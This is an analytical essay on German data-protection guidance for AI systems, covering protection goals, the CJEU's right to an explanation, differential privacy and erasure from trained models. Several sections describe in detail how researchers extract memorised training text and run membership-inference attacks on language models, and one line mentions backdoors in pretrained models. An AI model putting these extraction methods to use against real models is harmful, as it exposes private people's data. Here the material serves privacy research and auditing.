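During training, the authorities take availability to mean that the run continues reliably despite faults such as a defective part or a power cut. The usual meaning makes little sense here, because a run can last months and nobody can use a model whose parameters are still changing. The authorities ask developers to plan spare components, backups and enough storage. For example, if the computer saves the parameters every night, a power cut on day 40 of a run destroys at most a day's work instead of 40 days' work.

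Each saved version is also a copy of a model that may reveal its training data. In discussing confidentiality, the authorities warn that versions from the middle of training may still be vulnerable to attacks that extract this data. Every extra copy increases the risk of theft, so a developer with sixty nightly copies might keep only the last two or three and encrypt them. The SDM interprets every goal from the point of view of the people affected, and it is less obvious how this kind of availability protects them, since a failed training run mostly costs the developer money. A failed run matters to a patient mainly when the hospital is retraining the model to remove or correct her data.

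To ensure integrity under the guidance, developers must protect the training data and parameters from manipulation, and make sure that the data represent the people concerned and that the model can handle faulty or rare inputs. Suppose the hospital trains its readmission model on 100,000 genuine records, almost none from patients under thirty. The records meet KASTEL's definition of integrity because nobody has manipulated them. Under the guidance, the model's integrity is still at risk because the model may fail for young patients.

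The authorities acknowledge that this can conflict with data minimisation, and recommend beginning with a small data set and enlarging it only if necessary. If one patient in a hundred belongs to a certain minority, a set of 5,000 test records contains about 50 such patients. A model that errs on 10 per cent of them would make about five errors, but the count could easily be three or eight by chance. With 100,000 test records there would be about 1,000 such patients, and the hospital could measure the error rate to within about two percentage points. A hospital that minimises its data too much may therefore not notice that its model works badly for a small group.

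The requirement for unlinkability in design concerns proxies, which are data that stand in for something else. If the law forbids a company to use people's ethnic origin and the company instead uses a closely correlated attribute, such as postcode, the authorities count this as linking. The company may not derive the forbidden information even as an intermediate result for a permitted purpose.

This rule is useful because a learned model can use a person's origin without having a field called "origin" that an inspector could search for, as in a database. However, the authorities don't specify how close the correlation has to be, and almost every attribute correlates at least slightly with a protected one. The rule is also better suited to a company that chooses a proxy than to one whose model finds a proxy during training. If the pharmacy's model infers an illness from twenty harmless purchases,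 nobody decided to use a proxy. The authorities partly address this by requiring developers to check during development whether the system produces unwanted intermediate results. But to check whether a model treats people differently by origin, a developer usually needs to know their origin, which was not supposed to be used.

### The six empty cells

The authorities see nothing specific to AI in unlinkability, intervenability, availability or integrity when a system is introduced. This is mostly right for availability and integrity. A hospital that installs a model can check the file's fingerprint and keep the previous version, as with any other software. The model may perform worse on this hospital's patients than in the developer's tests, but the guidance covers that problem elsewhere, since developers should consider the planned use when they test the model and operators must keep evaluating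 its quality. Unlinkability at introduction also needs little beyond the usual access rights, if the developers have already settled the purpose.

Leaving out intervenability at introduction is harder to justify. Some models, such as *k-nearest-neighbour*, compare each new case with stored training records, so the developer has to ship those records with the model. The authorities note this under data minimisation, and add under confidentiality that a system running offline may require the data to be on every user's device. If a pharmacy chain installs such a model on 300 laptops and a customer then demands erasure, the chain has to reach all 300 copies. Ordinary software can create the same problem, but it doesn't usually contain other customers' records. The chain should arrange a way to update or withdraw every copy before distributing any.

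The omission of unlinkability in operation is the hardest to justify. Under data minimisation, the guidance states that using people's inputs or the system's outputs for further training changes the purpose of the processing. Since the guidance defines unlinkability as keeping to the purpose, this requirement belongs in the empty cell for unlinkability in operation.

Four months later, the same authorities described another kind of linking during operation in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and passes them to a language model with the question. The authorities assume that the operator usually doesn't know which personal data the model retained from training. The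 model can therefore combine data from a retrieved document with data it already contains, and the answer may not show this.

Suppose a pharmacist asks such a system to summarise a customer's orders. The retrieved passages mention a rare medicine and a small town, and the model has memorised a newspaper article about a patient there. The model might add a detail from the article to the summary, or the article might only affect how it words the summary. Separating the pharmacy's databases would not prevent this, because the linking happens inside the model. The authorities advise looking for effective measures while planning the system, but do not name one that would stop this linking. Experiments in which language models link pseudonymous accounts to real people are another reason to fill this cell.

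Availability in operation is a closer case. If a server crashes, it makes little difference whether it was running a learned model or a booking program. Some attacks exploit the model, such as inputs that take it unusually long to process, but ordinary databases have a similar problem with slow queries. Retraining is a problem more specific to learned models. If the pharmacy finds that its model discriminates, or has to remove someone's data from it, it may need to train a new one, which can take a long time. As with the poisoned spam filter, a spare copy doesn't help, so the pharmacy needs a fallback that works without the model, even if that is only staff doing the task by hand.

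### Scope and reception

The guidance does not cover the legal questions raised by scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, to collect data. It also excludes the use of other companies' models, whether an organisation trains them further or accesses them over the internet. The second gap is larger, because a pharmacy that wants a chatbot will probably license a language model instead of training one. The model's developer may be unable to answer the guidance's questions about the origin of the training data. The authorities acknowledge that further questions arise when the model and the application come from different providers.

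The guidance includes some sensible requirements for cases that it sets aside. Developers must not collect data from websites that clearly object to such reuse, for example in a robots.txt file, and must check whether a pre-trained model is trustworthy before training it further, since it could contain a backdoor.

The guidance has no separate goal for authenticity and covers it only under integrity, which requires personal data to be intact, complete, attributable and up to date. It recommends digital signatures and tells developers to check whether a data source is trustworthy. It also suggests storing a fingerprint of the raw data, but this does not help if the data was forged from the start. A separate goal would also prompt developers to check whether an instruction to the system really comes from the person entitled to give it, which the requirement that personal data be attributable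 does not cover.

The guidance does not discuss AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. According to Computer Weekly's *Was sagt der Datenschutz zu KI-Agenten?*, the European Data Protection Supervisor has warned that users may struggle to understand how an agent uses personal data and what it infers from them. An agent may also collect and combine data while running, so a developer cannot settle everything in the design phase, which is another reason to specify requirements for unlinkability in operation.

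Published reactions have been mild. A summary by the law firm Heuking, *New guidance from the Data Protection Conference on the legally compliant use* (2025), describes the guidance without criticising it. In July 2026, the data-protection authority of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern observed that most existing guides address high-risk AI and are very complex. Its own guide, LfDI MV's *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), is meant for small public bodies and companies with simpler systems, such as an internal chatbot. According to Haufe's *KI-Leitfaden gibt konkrete Handlungsanleitungen auch für Kanzleien*, the guide still uses the SDM to select measures. This suggests that the authority finds the goals useful but considers most existing guides too demanding for small organisations. In late November 2026, the Datenschutzkonferenz listed no newer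 version of its June 2025 guidance.

### What changed since 2019

Heuking credits the guidance with setting out specific measures for AI "for the first time", but the authorities had already done so in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Positionspapier der DSK zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2019). That paper applies the same seven goals to three groups of phases: design and data preparation, training and validation, and use with feedback. All 21 cells contain text, although several only require conventional IT security. According to the authors, the empty cells in the 2025 guidance are partly an improvement because a developer can see where AI adds nothing.

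For availability in training, the 2019 paper lists maximum response times and recovery from backups, as for any other system. The 2025 guidance adds that the training run itself must withstand faults. For availability in operation, the 2019 paper requires an organisation to be able to restore lost output and compensate promptly for a failure. For unlinkability in operation, it requires measures against unlawfully merging outputs. The 2025 guidance could have adapted both requirements, but it leaves these cells empty.

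The treatment of confidentiality has improved most. In 2019, the design-phase requirement was to keep unauthorised people away from the raw data. The new guidance starts from the fact that a model can reveal its training data even if nobody has broken into the database. The older paper covered part of this problem under data minimisation, with the example that a system built to distinguish people from objects must not also be able to identify the individuals in its training data.

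In 2019, the authorities warned that a company forbidden to use people's sex might still discriminate through proxies such as first names, weight or purchases, and told it to test for this. The 2025 guidance treats the substitution itself as linking, so a company can violate the goal of unlinkability by using a proxy even if its tests find no disadvantage for anyone.

The authorities also became less strict about the choice of model. The 2019 paper requires an organisation to prefer a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input, if it performs about as well as one that is not fully predictable. The organisation must also justify using a neural network instead of a simpler model such as a decision tree, whose yes-or-no questions a person can follow. The 2025 guidance contains neither general rule, but requires determinism for the parts of an output that matter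 to a decision.

In 2019, organisations had to document the decisive parameters behind an output. The 2025 guidance asks them to document the *known* decisive parameters. The change makes little difference for a decision tree, but an organisation using a neural network with millions of interdependent parameters could say that it does not know which ones were decisive, and would then have almost nothing to document.

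### Transparency without an account of the mechanism

According to both papers, merely naming the learning method does little for transparency. If a hospital tells patients only that it uses "a neural network", they still don't know whether the system's predictions are any good. The authorities want the hospital to establish how well the system works and how far people can explain its results. In the 2025 guidance, they consider that the chosen validation methods provide enough transparency during development.

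Suppose the hospital's readmission model estimates that 2,000 patients each have about a 0.3 chance of returning. If roughly 600 of them return, the estimate is reliable on average for this group. The hospital can check this without knowing how any training record influenced any prediction. But it learns little about a particular patient from this check, and she may want to know why her estimate was 0.3 and not 0.1.

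The 2019 paper adds *black-box tests* for models whose workings nobody can explain. Testers make up input data, vary them and observe how the output changes. These tests work with any kind of model and can reveal, for example, that changing only a patient's sex raises the estimated risk. According to the paper, patients mainly need to know that the hospital uses AI and where to find details, whereas a supervisory authority needs enough information to judge how reliably the system reaches its results.

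The authorities require decision-relevant output to be reproducible during operation if the system supports decisions about people, because a decision with legal or similarly serious effects may rest on probabilities but must not depend on chance. An estimate of 0.3 is acceptable if the same record always gives 0.3. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a list of likely ones, so with the same data it might recommend approving a customer's instalment plan on Monday and rejecting it on Tuesday.

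Reproducible output can still be arbitrary. Computers generate "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, and a company that always uses the same seed will get the same recommendation every time. If another seed would have reversed the recommendation, it still depended on luck. A better test is to run the system with many seeds and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

To reproduce last year's decision, the company also needs last year's model. The authorities normally require the company to minimise data by deleting an outdated model once it has trained a replacement on reduced data. They make an exception where deletion would conflict with logging duties or transparency, so the company may be able to keep the old model for reproducibility.

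With RAG, the operator can record which passages the system retrieved, and a user can compare them with the answer. This improves transparency, but according to the Datenschutzkonferenz, nobody can reliably tell how the language model turned those passages into the answer. The search is also opaque, since it represents each passage as a list of numbers whose precise meaning nobody can determine.

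### The right to an explanation

A person who receives an automated refusal needs to know more than how well the system works on average. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company that made the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

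A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought the data subject should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers. The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

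The duty applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that only calculates scores cannot easily avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to its customer. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the customer draws strongly on it.

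The ruling supports the German authorities' view that technical detail alone does not make a system transparent, and it also shows why validation is insufficient. Knowing that a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of customers doesn't help a customer who was refused decide whether to contest the decision. She needs to know which of her data the company used and how they affected the result.

The court's own suggestion is workable for a learned model. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. Suppose a model *f* gives a customer's data *x* a score of 0.42, and the company requires at least 0.5. The company looks for altered data *x′* that differ as little as possible from *x* and satisfy

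f(x′) ≥ 0.5.

The company finds that the score would have been 0.55 if she had lived at her address for five years instead of six months. It can tell her this in one sentence, and she can object if the address record is wrong. The company only has to run the model again, so it does not need to understand the parameters.

Being ten years older might also have raised her score above 0.5, and the company could mention only the less embarrassing reason. Such an explanation might also change one item but not others that normally change with it, and so describe a customer who could hardly exist. An authority could reduce these problems by requiring several alternatives and testing them itself. Reproducibility helps here because an inspector can only check the explanation if the model gives the same score when run again. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them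 to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### How far researchers can look inside

A company could explain a decision more fully if it could read the reasons directly from the model. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations to make this possible. One obstacle is that a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network's calculation, often represents many unrelated concepts. Anthropic's interpretability team describes this problem in its publication series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. If a neuron is active when the model refuses a customer, an analyst therefore cannot tell from that alone which concept contributed to the refusal.

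In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explained how his team hopes to have an impact with this research. He said the team had moved to "a more pragmatic vision", built on tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

The German authorities are right not to make transparency depend on a complete explanation of a model's mechanism as long as analysts cannot simply read its reasons from its neurons. An explanation drawn from the model's internal calculations might one day help a company answer a customer, but it would meet the CJEU's standard only if it described what the model actually did. An inspector could partly test this by changing the customer's data. If the company attributes a refusal to the customer's short time at her address, but the model still refuses her when the inspector enters a longer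 one, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

None of these methods identifies the past customers whose records led the model to treat a recent move as a risk. The authorities instead ask developers to document where the training data came from, how they were collected and whom they describe. An inspector can use this documentation to question the choice of a data set, but not to find out whose records led to a particular refusal.

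## Leakage of training data and differential privacy

The German guidance tells developers to test whether a model repeats its training data. Researchers use two main kinds of attack to find out what a model reveals about these data. In *extraction*, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training data he did not have. In *membership inference*, he already has a record and tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. Membership inference can be just as harmful. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that the clinic used a man's record also learns that he has HIV.

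### Extracting text from GPT-2

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the training texts. In 2020 many researchers nevertheless believed that large models memorised almost nothing, because these models predicted new text nearly as well as their training text. For example, the error of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of public web pages, was only about 10 per cent lower on its training text than on new text.

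Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found exceptions to this average. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts and looked for memorised ones among those it had given a high probability. Probability alone was a poor guide, since GPT-2 also gives a high probability to a count from 1 to 100 or a repeated sentence. They compared it with a second measure of predictability, such as the probability under a smaller model or the size of the text after file compression. A text that GPT-2 predicts easily but that hardly compresses may have been memorised. They selected 1,800 candidates, searched the web for them and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, confirming 604 as memorised. With the best combination of methods, 67 out of 100 candidates were memorised.

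Most of the 604 were harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 contained names of people who were not in the news, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. GPT-2 also reproduced a random 87-character string that appeared ten times in one training document and in no others.

The number 604 mostly reflects how extensively the researchers searched. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that generating far more text yielded more than 30 million different 50-token passages of training data from GPT-Neo, an openly available model. An extraction test that finds little may have been too small.

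### Books that a model knows by heart

An average can also mislead people about a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a notorious pirated collection that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability *p* that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which are *z*₁ to *z*₅₀:

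p = Pr(z₁ | prefix) × Pr(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × Pr(z₅₀ | prefix, z₁, …, z₄₉).

They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce a whole 50-token passage only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent of the time. To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found no passage that came near the threshold.

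Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, reproduced about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Yet at a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, the passages it could reproduce covered 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta. The model generated almost the entire Harry Potter novel when given just its first few words. If a hospital reports a low average extraction rate, an individual patient therefore learns very little about whether her own record can be extracted.

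How much an attacker can extract also depends on what the attacker already knows. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent when the prompt contained 800 tokens instead of 50. An insurer who holds half of a patient's file is therefore a stronger attacker than a stranger, and tests that use only short prompts do not cover this case.

Counting only exact copies misses some leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage that a model has practically no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A copy with a missing comma can still reveal a person's diagnosis. The safeguards in commercial products do not reliably prevent extraction either. In *Extracting books from production language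 models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from books from four such products.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is possible because a model usually predicts a text somewhat better after training on it. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them, so in the stronger attacks, the attacker trains *reference models* without the text and checks whether the model under attack predicts it unusually well by comparison.

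An attack's *true-positive rate* is the share of training records that it identifies, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random non-training record. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test how accurately a well-equipped attacker could tell whether an example was in the training data. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80.

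Their results also show that a record can leave a detectable trace even if nobody can extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. But to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the most exposed of them, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts. A developer who has tested only for extraction therefore cannot conclude that membership is secret.

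Many earlier experiments used older texts as training records and newer ones as the comparison, so an attack could succeed merely by recognising when a text was written. To avoid this, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair for training. They replaced part of the training data of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents, then repeated a late stage of its training in the original order. The institute's own version had seen the same data except for the replacements, which made it a better reference model than any real attacker would have.

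For documents that the model had been trained on once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the attack identified only 3.8 per cent of them. Someone who used the attack to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of them from the training data, would find about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag about 998 others.

However, detection rates varied widely around this average. An attacker who compared forum posts only with other forum posts detected 52 per cent of them. When the researchers inserted scientific papers eight times, they detected 79 per cent, although this test used only about 100 pairs. Evidence can also be combined across documents, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had been trained on a collection. A publisher might therefore be able to prove that a developer used its archive without being able to prove it for any one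 article.

Even then, the publisher needs a comparison with similar papers that neither version was trained on. Such scientific papers also became easier to predict, because the new version had trained on related ones. This shift was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper once, so without the comparison the publisher could easily mistake the shift for that effect.

### Why noninterference is too strict

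For ordinary programs, *noninterference* defines confidentiality in a way that does not depend on trying attacks. A program satisfies it if the outputs an attacker can see do not depend on the secret inputs. For example, the pharmacy's page of opening hours must look the same whatever its customers have ordered. An engineer can sometimes prove this by showing that no path leads from the orders to the page.

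Suppose a hospital demands the same of a training program *M*, which turns a collection of records *D* into a model *M(D)*. Every record is secret, so changing any one of them must never change the model. Let *D* contain the records d₁ to dₙ, and let e₁ to eₙ be any other records, perhaps invented ones. The hospital replaces one record at a time:

D₀ = (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)
D₁ = (e₁, d₂, …, dₙ)
…
Dₙ = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

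Each collection differs from the previous one in a single record, so noninterference requires M(D₀) = M(D₁) = … = M(Dₙ). The hospital would get the same model from 100,000 invented patients as from its real ones, so the program would have learned nothing from the data. Random choices during training do not change this, because the same argument then applies to the probability of each possible model.

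The hospital can still demand noninterference for records it keeps out of training, but for the records it trains on, it can only ask how much each one affects the model.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this difference in 2006. In a version now common, a training program is *differentially private* if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all *D*, *D′* and *S*. The symbols have the following meanings:

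- *M* is the training program, which makes some random choices.
- *D* and *D′* are any two collections of training data that differ in only one record.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that reveal a certain patient's diagnosis when asked. M(D) ∈ S means that training on *D* produces one of them.
- Pr is the probability over the program's random choices. It makes no assumption about how likely any particular data are.
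- ε (epsilon) determines the factor e^ε by which one record may raise the probability of a result. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and if ε is 1, it is about 2.7.
- δ (delta) is a small extra probability on top of this factor. It has to be far below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise a program that picked one of 100,000 patients at random and published her whole record would pass, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

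If ε and δ are both zero, one record may not change any probability, and the definition is as strict as noninterference. If ε is greater than zero, the argument about invented patients no longer works. Leaving out δ, each replacement may change a probability by up to a factor of e^ε, so *n* replacements may change it by up to e^(nε). For 100,000 records this limit is very large, so a model can still learn from the data.

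A program can meet the definition by adding random noise to its result. In the earlier example, the average length of stay of ten patients revealed one patient's exact stay. Suppose the hospital counts any stay longer than 30 days as 30 days. Changing one of the ten records can then shift the average by up to three days. To achieve ε = 1, the hospital can add noise with an average size of three days, drawn from a Laplace distribution, but this makes the result almost useless. With 10,000 patients, one record can shift the average by only 0.003 days, and noise with an average size of about four minutes is enough.

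For a learned model, engineers can change the training step. The private version is

θ_new = θ_old − (η/B) · (Σ clip(∇L(θ_old; xᵢ, yᵢ), C) + noise).

As before, θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇L for the list of slopes, here for one record. *B* is the number of records in the batch. The function clip scales down the slopes if their overall size exceeds *C*, which limits how much any one record can change the parameters at each step. The program then adds random noise in proportion to *C*, which helps conceal any one record's effect. Engineers can calculate ε and δ for the whole training run from the amount of noise, the number of steps and how often each record is likely to be used.

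Differentially private training limits a record's influence each time it uses the record, so nobody has to trace the record's effect on the model afterwards. This makes it possible to define confidentiality for a learned model. The definition also assumes an unusually strong attacker, who may know every other record, see all the parameters and have unlimited computing power. It does not cover an attacker who breaks into the database, because it limits only what he can learn from the model.

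### A limit on membership inference

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. Let *D* be the collection with her record and *D′* the same collection with another record in its place. Let *S* be all the models for which he would answer "yes". His true-positive rate is then the probability that *M(D)* is in *S*, and his false-positive rate is the probability that *M(D′)* is in *S*. Putting these into the definition gives

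true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Leaving out δ, this allows the following true-positive rates:

| ε | e^ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | At most 2.7% | At most 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | At most 7.4% | At most 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit | At most 30% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the formula limits the attacker's true-positive rate to 2,981 per cent, which is no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a limit of 99.97 per cent, which is hardly better. A reader told only that a model is "differentially private" therefore cannot tell whether the guarantee offers much protection.

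The attack on OLMo 2 identified 3.8 per cent of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. This is below the table's limit for ε = 2, although OLMo 2's developers had not used differential privacy. It does not show that OLMo 2 protects its training data better than a model trained with ε = 2, because the 3.8 per cent is an average over many documents for one attack, whereas the limit holds for every record and every attack. Other documents in the same experiment were much easier to detect.

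An auditor can also use the inequality to test a developer's claimed ε. If the developer claims ε = 1 but the auditor's attack catches 10 per cent of the test records with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, then either the auditor was lucky or the claim is wrong, perhaps because of a programming error. If the attack fails, the claim may still be wrong. The auditor cannot verify the claim by examining the finished model, because ε describes the training program, and a program with noise and one without could happen to produce the same parameters. A hospital that buys a model therefore has to inspect how the developer trained it or trust the developer.

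### What private training costs

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained from the start with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most about one in nine billion. The report compares its scores with those of two models trained without such protection:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
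|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe. But the large loss in general knowledge is still a plausible effect of private training, because the noise added during training conceals any fact that occurs in only one document, whether or not it is secret.

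Private training also needs more computation. Google Research's blog post on its VaultGemma model explains that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches. Each step used about 518,000 text sequences, because the same amount of noise matters less when averaged over more sequences.

Google found no memorisation in the model trained with differential privacy. When given the beginnings of about a million training passages, the model did not reproduce the rest of any of them, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had repeated some.

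VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be only part of a document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For *k* copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With seven copies and ε = 2, this is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee is practically worthless for such a document, although the model may not leak it.

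Developers can save effort by using differential privacy only when they *fine-tune* an existing model, that is, train it further on their own data. This still reduces accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned without protection assigned 90 per cent of news articles to the right topic. With differential privacy, the figure was 75 per cent at ε = 3 and 77 per cent at ε = 8. VaultGemma's accuracy on this task fell less, from 91 to 83 per cent at ε = 3. But when judging how two sentences relate, it was right only 36 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing among the three possible answers.

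These results give developers little reason to choose a large ε. Raising ε from 3 to 8 increased the permitted factor from 20 to almost 3,000 but improved the Llama model's performance by only about two percentage points in either task.

Private fine-tuning also leaves the original training data unprotected. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. For a hospital, this lack of protection may be acceptable if the original model was trained only on public texts and all patient records were introduced during fine-tuning. Google has continued to work on private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for auditing and deploying privately fine-tuned models.

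### Secrets that do not fit into one record

Brown, Lee and colleagues object in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that differential privacy protects records, whereas people want to protect secrets. In their example, Alice tells her friend Bob in a message that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Even if the developer treats everything Alice wrote as one record, her secret is still in Bob's messages. The guarantee weakens as more people discuss a secret, because the records of *k* people together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(kε). Yet information can remain secret even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for a year before publishing anything.

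Who should receive information also depends on the context. A crisis counsellor may tell an ambulance crew, but not an advertiser, what a caller said. Differential privacy does not distinguish between these recipients, since it limits what everyone can learn from the model.

One reply is that differential privacy guarantees a person only the protection she could have achieved by withholding her own data. Brown and colleagues accept that this guarantee holds even when other records contain the same secret. It is useful to a patient deciding whether to let the hospital use her record, because her decision will make little difference to what anyone can learn from the model. The guarantee works best when each patient has one record containing nearly everything sensitive about her, and less well when, for example, her sister's record mentions a hereditary disease that runs in the family.

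Developers could also choose a larger unit, such as a whole conversation or all the records of a family. This helps, but a larger unit usually requires more noise, and Bob may mention the divorce again in another conversation. To protect the secret itself, the developer would have to identify every text that refers to it, but differential privacy is attractive because nobody has to decide which parts of the data are sensitive.

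A third reply is that models leak less in practice than the proofs allow. Brown and colleagues concede this too, and Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma, which supports it. But Google tested only for exact and nearly exact copies, so the test would not detect a model revealing Alice's divorce in entirely new words. Removing duplicates does not solve the problem either, because Bob's message is not a copy of Alice's. The OLMo 2 experiment is another reason for caution, because the average effect of a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The guarantee is therefore weakest for repeated information, which models also retain most strongly.

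The objection shows that a differentially private model does not necessarily respect privacy, but it does not rule out stating a confidentiality goal for a learned model. Brown and colleagues recommend training only on texts whose authors meant them for the public, and fine-tuning on private data only for the user's own use. That would suit a writing assistant, but a hospital that wants to predict readmissions cannot follow this advice because it has to learn from some patients to help others. It would do better to treat each patient's whole file as one record and remove any information about relatives.

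Even then, the model can reveal things about people whose data the hospital or pharmacy never used. If the pharmacy's model learns from thousands of orders that buyers of a certain cream usually have a certain skin disease, it can infer that a new customer who buys the cream probably has the disease. Differential privacy allows this, because removing any one customer from the training data would barely change the inference. To protect the new customer, the pharmacy has to restrict what it uses the model for.

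## Erasure of personal data from trained models

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy to erase her data. The pharmacy deletes her profile from its databases, but it has also trained a chatbot on old customer emails, including hers. Intervenability, the protection goal that covers her right to erasure, is hardest to achieve for the trained model. Lawyers disagree about whether the model contains any information about her, and engineers have no cheap and reliable way to remove such information.

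### The Hamburg thesis

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, argues that a language model contains no personal data. If so, the pharmacy has nothing in its model to erase. The paper's main argument is based on how models split text into tokens. A typical language model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many other words, and holds only numbers that express how these fragments tend to follow each other. The authority concludes that the model does not store the name. In its view, a model's parameters also do not relate to anyone in the way that a vehicle identification number points to a particular car and so to its owner.

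Under this thesis, the woman can demand that the pharmacy correct or erase the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she has no rights over the model itself. The pharmacy could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

The argument about tokens would also imply that an ordinary database holds no personal data. A database stores "Müller" as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and every letter occurs in countless other names. The order of the letters makes it a name, and a model can store the order of tokens as probabilities. If it gives each of the name's four tokens in turn a probability of 99 per cent after the words "the patient in room 12 is", it will complete the name about 96 times out of 100.

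The authority also rejects the comparison with encrypted data, because no key can restore the complete training data from a model. This is true, but the woman is only asking about her own emails, which the model could still contain even if most of its training data cannot be recovered.

A better argument that models do not contain personal data is that extracting it takes too much effort. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not require disproportionate time, cost and labour. According to the Hamburg Commissioner, extraction usually takes a targeted attack by experts, who then need the training data to check the results. Some attacks fit this description, but someone who extracts a telephone number can check it by calling, and GPT-2 reproduced private contact details without any fine-tuning.

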